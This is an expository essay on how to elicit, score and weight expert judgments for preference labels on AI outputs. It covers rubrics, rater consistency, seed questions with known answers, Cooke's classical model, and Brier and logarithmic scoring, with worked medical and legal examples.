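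It is also uncertain whether the "excellent" answers were better. One lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs. But lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher-level answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have judged less carefully, or they may have been less impressed by extra length. An organiser who used the intended order as an answer key would give the senior lawyers less weight without knowing which explanation was right.

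The poor results for rubrics may also be specific to the ones tested. Legal experts wrote and reviewed them, but nobody had established that these rubrics could detect the differences the prompts created. Rubrics also do not guarantee agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts who applied the same criteria to the same professional answers reached a kappa of 0.589.

A rubric does record the reasons for a judgment. Nagl argues that rubrics should remain the default for legal exams because a candidate can see the standard and contest how an examiner applied it. Rubrics are similarly useful to developers, who can learn more about what to fix from a missed criterion about drug interactions than from a lost comparison.

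The two methods can also work together. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, used rubric scores to find pairs of legal answers with a clear difference in quality, then had people check each preference. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another about 80% of the time. This probably overstates agreement on ordinary pairs, because the team had dropped close calls and every pair on which the human checker disagreed with the scores. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead uses comparisons of answers during training to find criteria that the original rubric lacked. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with the fixed human-written rubrics.

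### How often raters repeat their own choices

A label is a poor guide to an expert's view if the expert would choose differently next week. In the most direct test, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten ordinary users compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called it "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better.

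Suppose each rater has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with the same probability each time. The formula that links two experts' agreement to their accuracy then gives a probability of 0.8 for a match rate of 68%, so one label in five contradicts the rater's usual preference. The true share may be somewhat lower, because raters could also answer "about the same" and some may have changed to that answer.

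There is less evidence on experts. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to patients' questions, some written by physicians and some by language models. Each physician later rated six of the answers again. Of these 36 repeated ratings, 35 matched the original on whether the answer was medically correct, 31 on whether it was relevant, and only 17 on whether it communicated the risks. To judge how well an answer communicates risks, a physician has to notice what it leaves out, which may be why those ratings changed so often. The sample was small, and the physicians rated single answers rather than comparing them.

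Wording can also shift judgments. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed a dataset in which ordinary raters scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the raters' pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. This result rests on only three pairs of requests, which the researchers themselves judged to match in meaning. In another dataset, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, perhaps because they had no stable opinion about a greeting.

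Reversing the order of the answers made less difference in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where raters stayed consistent after a long delay. But they were rating how similar two answers were, so the order could not favour either answer.

Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak safeguard. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped four choices made by each of 50 online raters, presenting the answer the rater had rejected as the one they had picked. Thirty-nine of the 50 detected none of the four swaps, and some raters justified the answer they had rejected.

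Close calls also cause much of the disagreement between raters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among human raters were cases where one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both raters picked a side, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Banning ties, as in the study of lawyers, makes raters guess in many of these cases, and the guesses look like firm preferences. If ties are allowed, raters will differ in how readily they declare one. Letting raters answer with a probability, such as "55% for A", avoids both problems.

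### Asking for a probability

An organiser can score experts' calibration only if they state probabilities. Suppose two lawyers each choose the right answer in 14 of 20 seed comparisons, but one states 70% confidence every time and the other 95%. The first expected to get 14 right and the second 19, a difference the organiser would miss if the lawyers had recorded only their choices. When the second lawyer is 95% sure about a new pair, the organiser has a reason to treat that as closer to 70%.

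Asking for a probability should add little work, since most of the effort goes into reading the answers. Defining what the probability refers to is harder. "A is better" is too vague to score, because nothing that happens later will settle it. "A contains the right diagnosis" can be scored, and so can "most of a panel of five specialists would choose A", although the latter only tests how well an expert predicts other experts. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, add that experts must expect the scoring rule to give them their best score when they state what they really believe.

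"Much better" and "slightly better" describe the size of a difference, not how certain the expert is, so they can't replace probabilities. A physician can be 95% sure that A is slightly better, or 60% sure that A is much better because B may contain a fatal dose.

### Estimating quantities with the four-step question

A preference is not a quantity, but it often depends on one, such as how many patients a treatment harms. Risk analysts usually ask for such quantities as a range, and experts tend to make the range too narrow. The traditional question fixes the level of confidence in advance, for example by asking for a range that the expert is 80% sure contains the truth. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a version that lets experts set the range first and state their confidence afterwards:

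1. What is the lowest realistic value?
2. What is the highest realistic value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, in percent, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Analysts then rescale the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 10, a lowest value of 4 and a confidence of 60%. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the gap of 6 between the two values by 80/60, which gives 8, and moves the lower limit to 2.

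Across three studies, 79 experts in public health and ecology forecast disease rates or the size of marine animal populations. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier research. Two of the studies compared the formats directly, and the four-step question did better by 0.61 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the real benefit could be very small. These studies tested forecasts of quantities, not judgments of AI outputs.

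The order of the steps probably matters little. Some analysts ask for the limits first because they fear that experts will otherwise stay too close to their best estimate. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020, *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*) tested the effect of order in three experiments with 550 members of the public. Asking for the best estimate last had no significant effect on its accuracy in eight of nine tests, and none on the calibration of the ranges. Earlier experiments they review suggest two other explanations for the benefit. People recall more varied evidence when they consider each limit separately, and they are better at judging a range they have already made than at producing one to fit a given percentage.

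### Separating the facts from the trade-off

Some of the questions behind a preference have answers that the organiser can look up. For example, if two responses recommend different doses, the organiser can ask whether each dose exceeds the safe limit. Other questions need an estimate, and some depend only on what the expert values.

A patient in Bologna and colleagues' data asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, was like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby "if I got pregnant". GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 both answered that it is not an antibiotic and can cause severe birth defects. GPT-4 added that women need pregnancy tests before, during and after treatment. Llama also advised anyone who becomes pregnant to stop the drug immediately and tell their doctor, who might discuss ending the pregnancy.

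Physicians can check whether a pregnant patient should stop the drug at once, and the text of each answer shows whether it includes this advice. The four-step format suits the factual question of how many people who send this message are already pregnant, and the clinic could later check the estimates by following up a sample of patients. But no follow-up can establish whether warning one pregnant person is worth raising abortion with many people who are not pregnant.

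To separate the last two parts, the organiser can ask each physician how many people who are not pregnant they would accept upsetting to warn one who is. If the physician says 20, Llama's answer is better when more than 1 in 21 senders, or 4.8%, are pregnant. If the physician says 5, the threshold is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Three imaginary physicians might answer like this:

| Physician | Estimated share already pregnant | People worth upsetting to warn one | Threshold | Preferred answer |
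|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 10% | 20 | 4.8% | Llama |
| Dr Baker | 10% | 5 | 16.7% | GPT-4 |
| Dr Chen | 2% | 20 | 4.8% | GPT-4 |

Adams and Baker agree on the facts, and Adams and Chen agree on the trade-off. If the experts were asked only to choose an answer, Baker and Chen would appear to agree, with Adams as the outlier. If the follow-up finds that 8% of senders are pregnant, Chen should switch to Llama's answer, but Baker has no reason to.

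The organiser should still ask for an overall choice. If Adams prefers GPT-4's answer despite these numbers, the calculation has probably left something out, such as the value of knowing when to take a pregnancy test. Similarly, the lawyers' rubrics may have failed because a list of parts can miss what makes the whole answer good.

Bologna and colleagues' study of physicians gives some support for checking facts separately. When the physicians rated single sentences instead of whole answers, their agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 to 0.90, while their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. The 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study used a version of kappa that assumes one-in-three agreement by chance on a three-point scale, however lopsided the ratings. Two physicians who each approved 97% of sentences at random, without reading them, would score about 0.91.

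Physicians' own answers, which were shorter than the models', scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when raters judged them sentence by sentence. The models' answers scored at least 0.92 either way. Raters seem to have marked short answers down for correctness when their real complaint was lack of detail.

Checking an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results and removed most of the extra time. But these checks cannot catch omissions. Even if every sentence in GPT-4's answer about Accutane is correct, the answer omits that a patient who is already pregnant should stop taking the drug.

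## Writing seed questions with known answers

Dr Chen estimates that 2% of the people asking about Accutane are already pregnant. An organiser can check this only by following those people up, which takes months. Seed questions indicate sooner how far to trust Chen. Most of the advice on writing them comes from risk analysis, where the answers are quantities. Hemming and colleagues recommend that seed questions require the same knowledge as the target questions and use a similar format. The answers should be hard to guess, but experts should know enough to form a reasonable view. At least two people who know the field should review the questions.

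Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seeds that ask for a prediction on the same subject as the target question. In their example, experts in November 2019 estimate how many European children went unvaccinated between 2015 and 2018, a month before the World Health Organization publishes the figures. The target question asks about 2030. Organisers often can't write seeds like this. One panel had to judge the effects of a parasite on a species of oyster for which no data existed, so its seeds asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the seeds asked about past price changes and the targets about future ones. Hanea and Nane accept seeds about either a neighbouring subject or a past event, but consider a seed about a past event in a neighbouring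 subject a last resort.

Experts can look up the answers to seed questions about past events, so Hanea and Nane want remote experts to answer these during a call with the organiser. Predictions need no supervision. Hanea and Nane also warn against seed questions that only test memory. For example, asking for the maximum dose of a drug is a poor choice for physicians who will compare treatment plans, because that task means weighing several uncertain things at once.

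They ask for seed questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on one another. A seed for preference labels should therefore show two full answers to a realistic request and ask for the probability that one is better, as the target questions do. The organiser can then mix seeds and targets so that experts do not know which questions count towards their scores.

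Difficulty is harder to get right, because seeds that no expert can answer are as useless for setting weights as seeds that everyone gets right. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from AI research papers, with results showing which idea worked better. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds predicted the winner of each of 45 pairs, and their majority was right on 48.9%. Picking the best researcher on each topic afterwards raised this to 60.0%. But if five people tossed coins over nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would get 69% right on average, so these pairs give no sign that any of the researchers could do the task. The outcomes could still be predicted to some extent, since a version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier pairs got 77% of the full set of 1,585 right.

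The specialists who review the seeds cannot join the panel, because they have seen the answers. In a field with ten qualified people, two reviewers use up a fifth of the candidates. But without a review, wrong answers stay in the seeds. When Wen and colleagues had people check samples of their pairs against the original papers, 11% of the recorded winners were wrong in the first round and 2.5% in the fourth. The most common mistake was misreading whether a higher or lower score was better on a measure. If 11% of the answers are wrong, an expert who is always right scores 89% and one who is right 80% of the time scores 73%, so the 20-point gap between them shrinks to about 16.

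### Where known answers come from

Later events are the most convincing source of answers because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. Breast-screening programmes use them to test the people who read mammograms (breast X-rays). *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes an Australian test of 60 cases. A biopsy had confirmed cancer in 20, and a second screen two years later had found nothing in the other 40. An organiser could build similar seeds by having a model write two assessments of an old case, only one of which reaches the diagnosis a biopsy later confirmed.

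Expert opinion can be a poor substitute for a known outcome. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers scored ideas for AI research projects, some from a language model and some from people, before and after other researchers carried them out. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness beforehand, against 4.83 for people's. Afterwards they scored 4.13 for effectiveness, against 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers had often assumed at first that an idea would work, and an answer key based on their early scores would have kept that assumption.

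Outcomes can take a long time to arrive. *Look how far we have come*, a review of training for mammogram readers, notes that screening in high-income countries finds only about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, so auditing a reader's real work can take several years. Questions based on existing records avoid this wait. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides 11,488 pairs of research ideas with measured results. But experts may recognise old cases. Wen and colleagues dropped three of their 225 predictions because the researcher had already read about both ideas.

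Outcomes also involve luck, which matters more for treatments than for diagnoses. Suppose a sound treatment plan cures 70% of patients and a poor one 50%. If the organiser compares one patient on each plan and only one recovers, there is a 30% chance that it is the patient on the poor plan.

An organiser who cannot wait can take a good answer and plant a mistake in it, such as a tenfold overdose. Nobody needs to establish how good the original was, because the altered copy is almost certainly worse. Medical journals have tested peer reviewers this way. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which hundreds of reviewers for the *BMJ* each read papers containing nine planted major errors and found three or fewer on average. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which no reviewer found more than five of eight. An expert who notices a third of planted errors and guesses on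 the remaining pairs would choose the better answer 67% of the time, so better experts could score much higher.

Showing the two versions side by side can give the error away, however, because the expert only has to find where they differ. Pairing the altered answer with one written independently hides the change, but the independent answer may have its own faults, and someone must confirm that the planted error outweighs them. Planted errors also cover only the mistakes their writer thought of, though these can include omissions. For example, deleting Llama's advice to stop taking Accutane would test whether physicians notice that it is missing.

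Answers written at different quality levels, like those the lawyers compared, are closer to real targets because they differ in many ways at once. But the answer key records only what the organiser intended, and the most senior lawyers agreed with it least. Pairing a strong model with a weak one has the same problem. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), people preferred Llama-3.1-70B's answer to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's on only 63 of 100 requests. An organiser who assumed the larger model always did better would mark the other 37 choices as mistakes, although the smaller model's answer may sometimes have been better.

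Mathematics offers firmer answers because a computer can check every step of an argument written in a proof language such as Lean. The organiser can pair an argument that has passed this check with one that contains a false step and ask mathematicians which is sound. An argument can fail the check merely because it lacks detail, so the organiser also needs a proof that the suspect step is false. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If both arguments are valid, a computer check cannot determine which is clearer or more useful, which may be what the target questions are about.

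### Gold questions and borrowed opinions

Companies that collect labels from ordinary raters often include questions with expected answers, called gold or golden questions, to catch inattentive ones. To make golden questions for preference labels, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, had a reward model score pairs of answers and picked the pairs where its prediction of the preferred answer was most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the answer it scored higher matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

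In a test of 90 online raters, those who answered every golden question correctly also matched the dataset's labels more often on the other pairs. Golden questions separated careful from careless raters better than questions that told people which option to select.

This works because an attentive rater should agree with an obvious majority view. But specialists on an expert panel are usually attentive, and any reader could often judge the pairs that are easiest for a reward model. If the reward model has learned to favour confident but mistaken medical answers, a specialist who rejects them will fail the test.

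Other "gold" answers are also opinions. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests when models should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed. The gold judgments in *Beyond the Surface* pool the verdicts of three models, and people agreed with them on 74 of 100 pairs. Chance would produce about 54 matches, so kappa is only about 0.43. A single test can mix verified answers with opinions. In the test described in *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, biopsies had confirmed the 15 cancers among 110 cases, but three experts' opinions set the correct recall decision for the other 95 women.

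Requiring experts to agree unanimously on the answer to a seed question removes careless mistakes but not mistakes they share. It also discards many of the hard cases where expertise matters most. Weights based on seed questions reward agreement with whoever wrote the answer key, even when the key is wrong. For example, if only one reviewer of Humanity's Last Exam knew of a decades-old paper that contradicted the key, that reviewer would be given less weight for answering correctly.

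### Whether skill carries over to the targets

Even good seeds differ from many target questions in having answers that someone can check. A physician who is excellent at spotting wrong doses may be no better than others at judging how much caution a worried patient needs. Weights based on the seeds would then give that physician extra influence over questions on which they have no special skill.

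The closest evidence comes from mammogram reading, because researchers can compare readers' test scores with their real work. In an abstract in *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019), Chen, James and colleagues did this for 447 readers in the British screening programme. Scores on the annual test had a correlation of 0.19 with readers' cancer detection rates over three years, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in those rates. Scores had no detectable correlation with how often readers recalled women for further tests. The true relationship with detection rates is probably stronger, since cancers are rare and luck affects each reader's rate. *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018* also mentions an earlier study, in a single region, that found a strong correlation.

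A smaller study, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, compared 41 readers' test results with the change in their real detection rates around the time they first took the test. Readers who found more of the cancers in the test improved more, with a correlation of 0.69, but so did readers who wrongly flagged more of the healthy cases. The test may therefore have identified readers who were becoming more willing to recall women rather than more skilled.

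In these studies, the test and the job were the same task. If test scores predict performance only weakly even then, there is little reason to assume that scores on diagnosis show who is good at judging tone or caution. However, experienced experts in the 1988 work had an advantage on questions from their own field, which suggests that relevant seeds do measure expertise, though only on questions with known answers. Risk analysts can also set weights using some seeds and test them on others, but this too only covers questions with known answers.

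The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and forecasters with strong records predicted threats to humanity. Many of the questions will stay unanswered for decades. Thirty-eight of the 172 now have answers, and participants' accuracy on those had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks up to 2100. This suggests that giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would have changed the group's long-term estimates very little. It does not show that skill on short-term questions fails to carry over to long-term ones, because nobody knows the right estimates for 2100.

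None of this evidence comes from preference labels, but an organiser can collect some that does. If experts who do well on planted errors also do better on cases whose outcomes become known later, their skill extends at least to those cases. No such test exists for questions of value, so seed scores don't justify giving Baker's trade-off less weight than Adams's.

### How many seeds to ask

Suppose one expert gets 18 of 20 seed questions right and another gets 12. The 95% interval for true accuracy runs from about 0.70 to 0.97 for the first expert and from about 0.39 to 0.78 for the second. The intervals overlap, and the second includes 0.5, the accuracy of someone who guesses. The six-question gap is even weaker evidence that their accuracy differs if the organiser singled them out as the best and worst of a panel. Among ten experts who are each right 75% of the time, luck alone puts the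 best nearly six questions ahead of the worst on average.

Detecting smaller differences in accuracy takes far more seed questions. Two experts who are right 80% and 70% of the time would each have to answer about 290 to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experts in *Edustories* (2026), who predicted how real classroom cases had turned out, ranged in accuracy only from 57% to 64%. Distinguishing even the best of them from the worst would take nearly 800 questions each.

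Risk analysts use far fewer. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds, and Hanea and Nane advise at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions. These numbers can be enough to expose severe overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges are accurate should miss the truth on one or two of 15 seeds, while an expert whose ranges are right only half the time will miss it on seven or eight. The numbers are too small for finer distinctions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. Hanea and Nane add that questions with a few fixed options, such as "A or B", need many more seeds than quantities do. Twenty comparisons are therefore enough to distinguish an excellent expert from someone who guesses,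 but not to rank the people in between.

Paying experts by their scores can weaken the test further. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, a rater who earns a bonus for passing puts in only enough effort to score just above the pass mark. Adding golden questions then reduces uncertainty about who will pass, but much more slowly than if effort stayed fixed.

### Several seeds from one case or one model

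All these numbers rest on the assumption that seeds are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The classical model's formula for statistical accuracy, the p-value for the hypothesis that an expert's stated probabilities are right, rests on a similar assumption. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, investigates what happens when the assumption fails. In one study, eight of the seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in 2016. An unforeseen global surge would push all eight above the experts' estimates, and the formula would count eight separate errors even though they had the same cause.

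Calleo simulated experts whose stated probabilities were exactly right. A test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of them. With 20 seeds, it rejected 4% when the seeds were independent and 25% under the strongest dependence. With 100 strongly dependent seeds, it rejected 68%, because the formula counted every additional seed as independent evidence. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them provides more evidence than about 15 independent seeds.

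Calleo estimated that the 21 seeds in a published study on political violence were worth about 11 independent ones. The estimates were about 13 for the 18 seeds in a published study on terrorism and about 11 for the 20 seeds in one on oil and growth. These estimates depend on which seeds are assumed to be related, and under other assumptions the 21 seeds were worth from 8 to 15. With only one set of outcomes, nobody can fully separate a shared surprise from an expert's own bias.

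Correcting for dependence did not improve the pooled answers in Calleo's simulations. Dependence lowered the scores of good and bad experts alike, so the better experts usually kept most of the weight. Dependence does more harm when an organiser excludes everyone who scores below a fixed threshold such as 0.05, because many of those excluded may be well calibrated.

Calleo's work concerns estimates of quantities, but comparisons of AI outputs are open to the same mistake, since it is convenient to draw several pairs from one case. A physician who misreads a patient's illness will probably misjudge every pair about that patient. For seeds that experts get simply right or wrong, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the loss:

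effective seeds = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of seeds, m is the number drawn from each case, and r is the correlation between being right on one pair and being right on another from the same case. If r is 0.25, 20 seeds are worth the following:

| Source of the 20 pairs | Equivalent number of independent seeds |
|---|---|
| 20 cases, one pair each | 20 |
| 10 cases, two pairs each | 16 |
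| 5 cases, four pairs each | 11 |
| 2 cases, ten pairs each | 6 |
| 1 case | 3 or 4 |

With four pairs from each of five cases, the interval widens to about 0.62–0.98 for the expert who got 18 right and about 0.33–0.82 for the expert who got 12 right.

If one model writes every answer, an expert's mistakes on the seeds can be correlated, even when each seed comes from a different case. For example, if the model tends to cite guidelines confidently whether or not they are current, an expert who trusts such citations may repeatedly be wrong for the same reason. A correlation of only 0.1 across all 20 pairs would make them about as informative as seven independent pairs. The same problem arises if one language model plants all the errors, or if the organiser takes many pairs from one source. The 11,488 pairs of research ideas, for example, come from only 724 leaderboards, an average of about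 16 pairs each. Using one pair per case and answers from several models is safer, but the experts then have to read a new case for every seed.

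## Scoring experts and computing their weights

The organiser needs a rule for turning the experts' answers to the seed questions into weights. Roger Cooke designed the classical model's rule for quantities, so it suits the estimates behind a preference, such as the share of people asking about Accutane who are already pregnant. For preferences themselves, the organiser must score either the probability an expert states or just their choice of A or B.

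### The classical model step by step

For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true value lies below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. Suppose a seed question asks how many of 100 biopsied lumps were cancerous, and a physician answers 5, 15 and 25. These numbers create four bins:

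| Bin | Probability implied by the physician's answer |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.05 |
| Above 5, up to 15 | 0.45 |
| Above 15, up to 25 | 0.45 |
| More than 25 | 0.05 |

If 18 of the lumps were cancerous, the true value falls in the third bin. Over many seeds, the true values should fall into the four bins in roughly these proportions. The organiser measures the mismatch with a quantity called relative information:

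I(s, p) = sum over the bins of s × ln(s / p)

Here s is the share of true values that fell in a bin and p is the probability the expert gave that bin. An empty bin adds nothing, and the total is zero when the shares match the probabilities. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, the total multiplied by 2N, where N is the number of seeds, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the p-value, the chance that an expert with correct probabilities would show a mismatch at least this large.

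Suppose Dr Adams and Dr Chen, two of the physicians who judged the Accutane answers, each answer ten seeds. Adams's true values fall 0, 5, 5 and 0 times in the four bins:

2 × 10 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)] = 2.1

The p-value is 0.55. Chen's fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times:

2 × 10 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] = 15.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.002. Six of the ten true values lay outside Chen's ranges, when only one should have.

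An expert could score well on statistical accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also computes an information score. It spreads the probability in each bin evenly across that bin, then compares the result with a distribution spread evenly over the whole possible range. For the physician who answered 5, 15 and 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, the bins take up 5%, 10%, 10% and 75% of the scale:

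0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.75) = 1.22

An answer of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and doubling its width to 30, 50 and 70 lowers the score to 0.55. But a wide range can also score high, because the score measures how concentrated the probability is. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17. An expert's final information score is the average over all the seeds.

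When a quantity has no natural limits, the scale runs from the lowest to the highest number any expert gave, extended if necessary to include the true value, with 10% added at each end. An expert's information score therefore depends partly on the other experts' answers, although their statistical accuracy does not.

### From scores to weights

Each expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy multiplied by information. If Adams and Chen had equal information scores, Adams would get about 300 times Chen's weight, or 99.7% of the total. Chen could not make up the difference by giving narrower ranges. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Even with three times Adams's information score, Chen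 would get only 1% of the weight. Cooke intended the weights to work this way so that experts could not compensate for being wrong by being precise.

Adding Dr Baker, whose true values fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 times in the four bins, gives a panel of three. The information scores here are invented:

| Physician | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 81.5% |
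| Baker | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 18.0% |
| Chen | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.5% |

The organiser then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for each target question. For example, the three physicians might estimate what share of people asking about Accutane are already pregnant. Adams prefers Llama's answer if that share is above 4.8%.

| Physician | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | Chance that the share is above 4.8% |
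|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5%, 10%, 20% | 95% |
| Baker | 4%, 10%, 25% | 89% |
| Chen | 1%, 2%, 4% | 5% |
| Pooled, equal weights | | 63% |
| Pooled, performance weights | | 94% |

The seed scores therefore raise the probability that Llama's answer is better, by Adams's standard, from 63% to 94%.

Averaging the experts' distributions gives a different result from averaging their quantiles. The three physicians' quantiles average 3.3%, 7.3% and 16.3%, which would put the chance of a share above 4.8% at 78%, compared with 63% from averaging the distributions. The averaged quantiles form a moderate estimate that none of the physicians holds, while the averaged distribution keeps Chen's view as a one-in-three possibility with equal weights, or a very small one when Chen's weight is 0.5%.

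A common variant of the model recalculates the information score for each target question. An expert who gives a wider range on an unfamiliar question then has less influence on the pooled answer. This works only if experts know which questions they are less sure of. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that it works better when experts have more training in stating probabilities.

### The cut-off and its side effects

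The full model also gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off, whatever their information score. The organiser can set the cut-off at a conventional level such as 0.05, which would exclude Chen, or low enough to include everyone. The organiser can also try each expert's statistical accuracy as the cut-off, score each resulting pool on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keep the best-scoring pool. Cooke notes that this last option usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

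Experts with no weight still affect the results, because their answers help set the scale for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets in which the pool gave all its weight to two experts. Removing a third expert, who had no weight, lowered the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. They also describe a defence study in which three experts tied for the best possible score on 13 seeds, but the pool of all three scored worse than any of them alone.

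Small differences in statistical accuracy mean little, yet they change the weights. With ten seeds, the highest possible score is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Hanea and Nane compare an expert with this score to another who gave the same answers except for four medians, which exactly equalled the true values. The second expert scored only 0.39, because the model counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it, which changed the counts to 1, 6, 2 and 1. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated and warn against interpreting such a difference. But if the experts' information scores are similar, the weighting formula gives the first about twice the weight of the second.

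The p-values are also rough with so few seeds, because each outer bin should contain only half a true value on average. Cooke (2008) reports that removing one of ten seeds often changes the pool's statistical accuracy by a factor of two or three. The model can reliably distinguish Adams from Chen, but not two experts who score 0.8 and 0.4.

The formula can also give almost all the weight to a badly overconfident expert if the others score even lower, for example if one expert scores 0.0001 and the rest score 0.000001. Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights in such cases.

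### Scoring a stated probability

Cooke's method has a version for experts who give the probability of an event instead of quantiles, such as a physician who says there is a 70% chance that answer A contains the right diagnosis. Experts sort events into probability bins, such as 60–70% or 70–80%. The organiser then compares each bin's midpoint with the share of its events that occurred, and combines the mismatches into one p-value.

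*Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) cites a rule of thumb for how many seed questions are needed to score an expert's calibration. Each probability bin should contain enough events that at least four are expected to occur and at least four are expected not to. The bin from 0 to 10% alone would need 80 events, and ten bins would need 288 in total. Preference questions need only half as many, because "30% for A" means the same as "70% for B" and the two bins can be merged, but 144 is still too many for most specialists.

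Hanea and Nane tried an alternative test that avoids the approximation behind the p-value, but it compares only the total number of events that occurred with the total expected. Suppose a physician gives A a 95% chance of being better on 20 pairs and a 5% chance on another 20. A is better in 15 of the first group and 5 of the second. The physician expected A to be better 20 times in total, and it was, so the test gives a perfect score even though the physician was 95% sure on every pair and right on only 75% of them.

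The Brier score and the logarithmic score are more practical because they give each answer its own penalty:

Brier penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower averages are better for both. Consider again the two lawyers who were each right on 14 of 20 seed comparisons, one always 70% confident and the other always 95% confident:

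| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 50% (no opinion) | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The 95% lawyer scores worse than someone who answers 50% every time, despite picking the right answer more often than chance. Splitting the Brier penalty shows why. Of the lawyer's 0.2725, 0.0625 is the squared gap between 95% and 70%, which measures poor calibration. A perfectly calibrated lawyer who is right 70% of the time would still receive the other 0.21.

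The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for extreme answers. An expert who gives the right answer a probability of zero receives a Brier penalty of 1 but an infinite logarithmic penalty, so a single typing error could ruin their logarithmic score. Organisers who use the logarithmic score therefore usually limit how close to 0 or 1 a probability can be.

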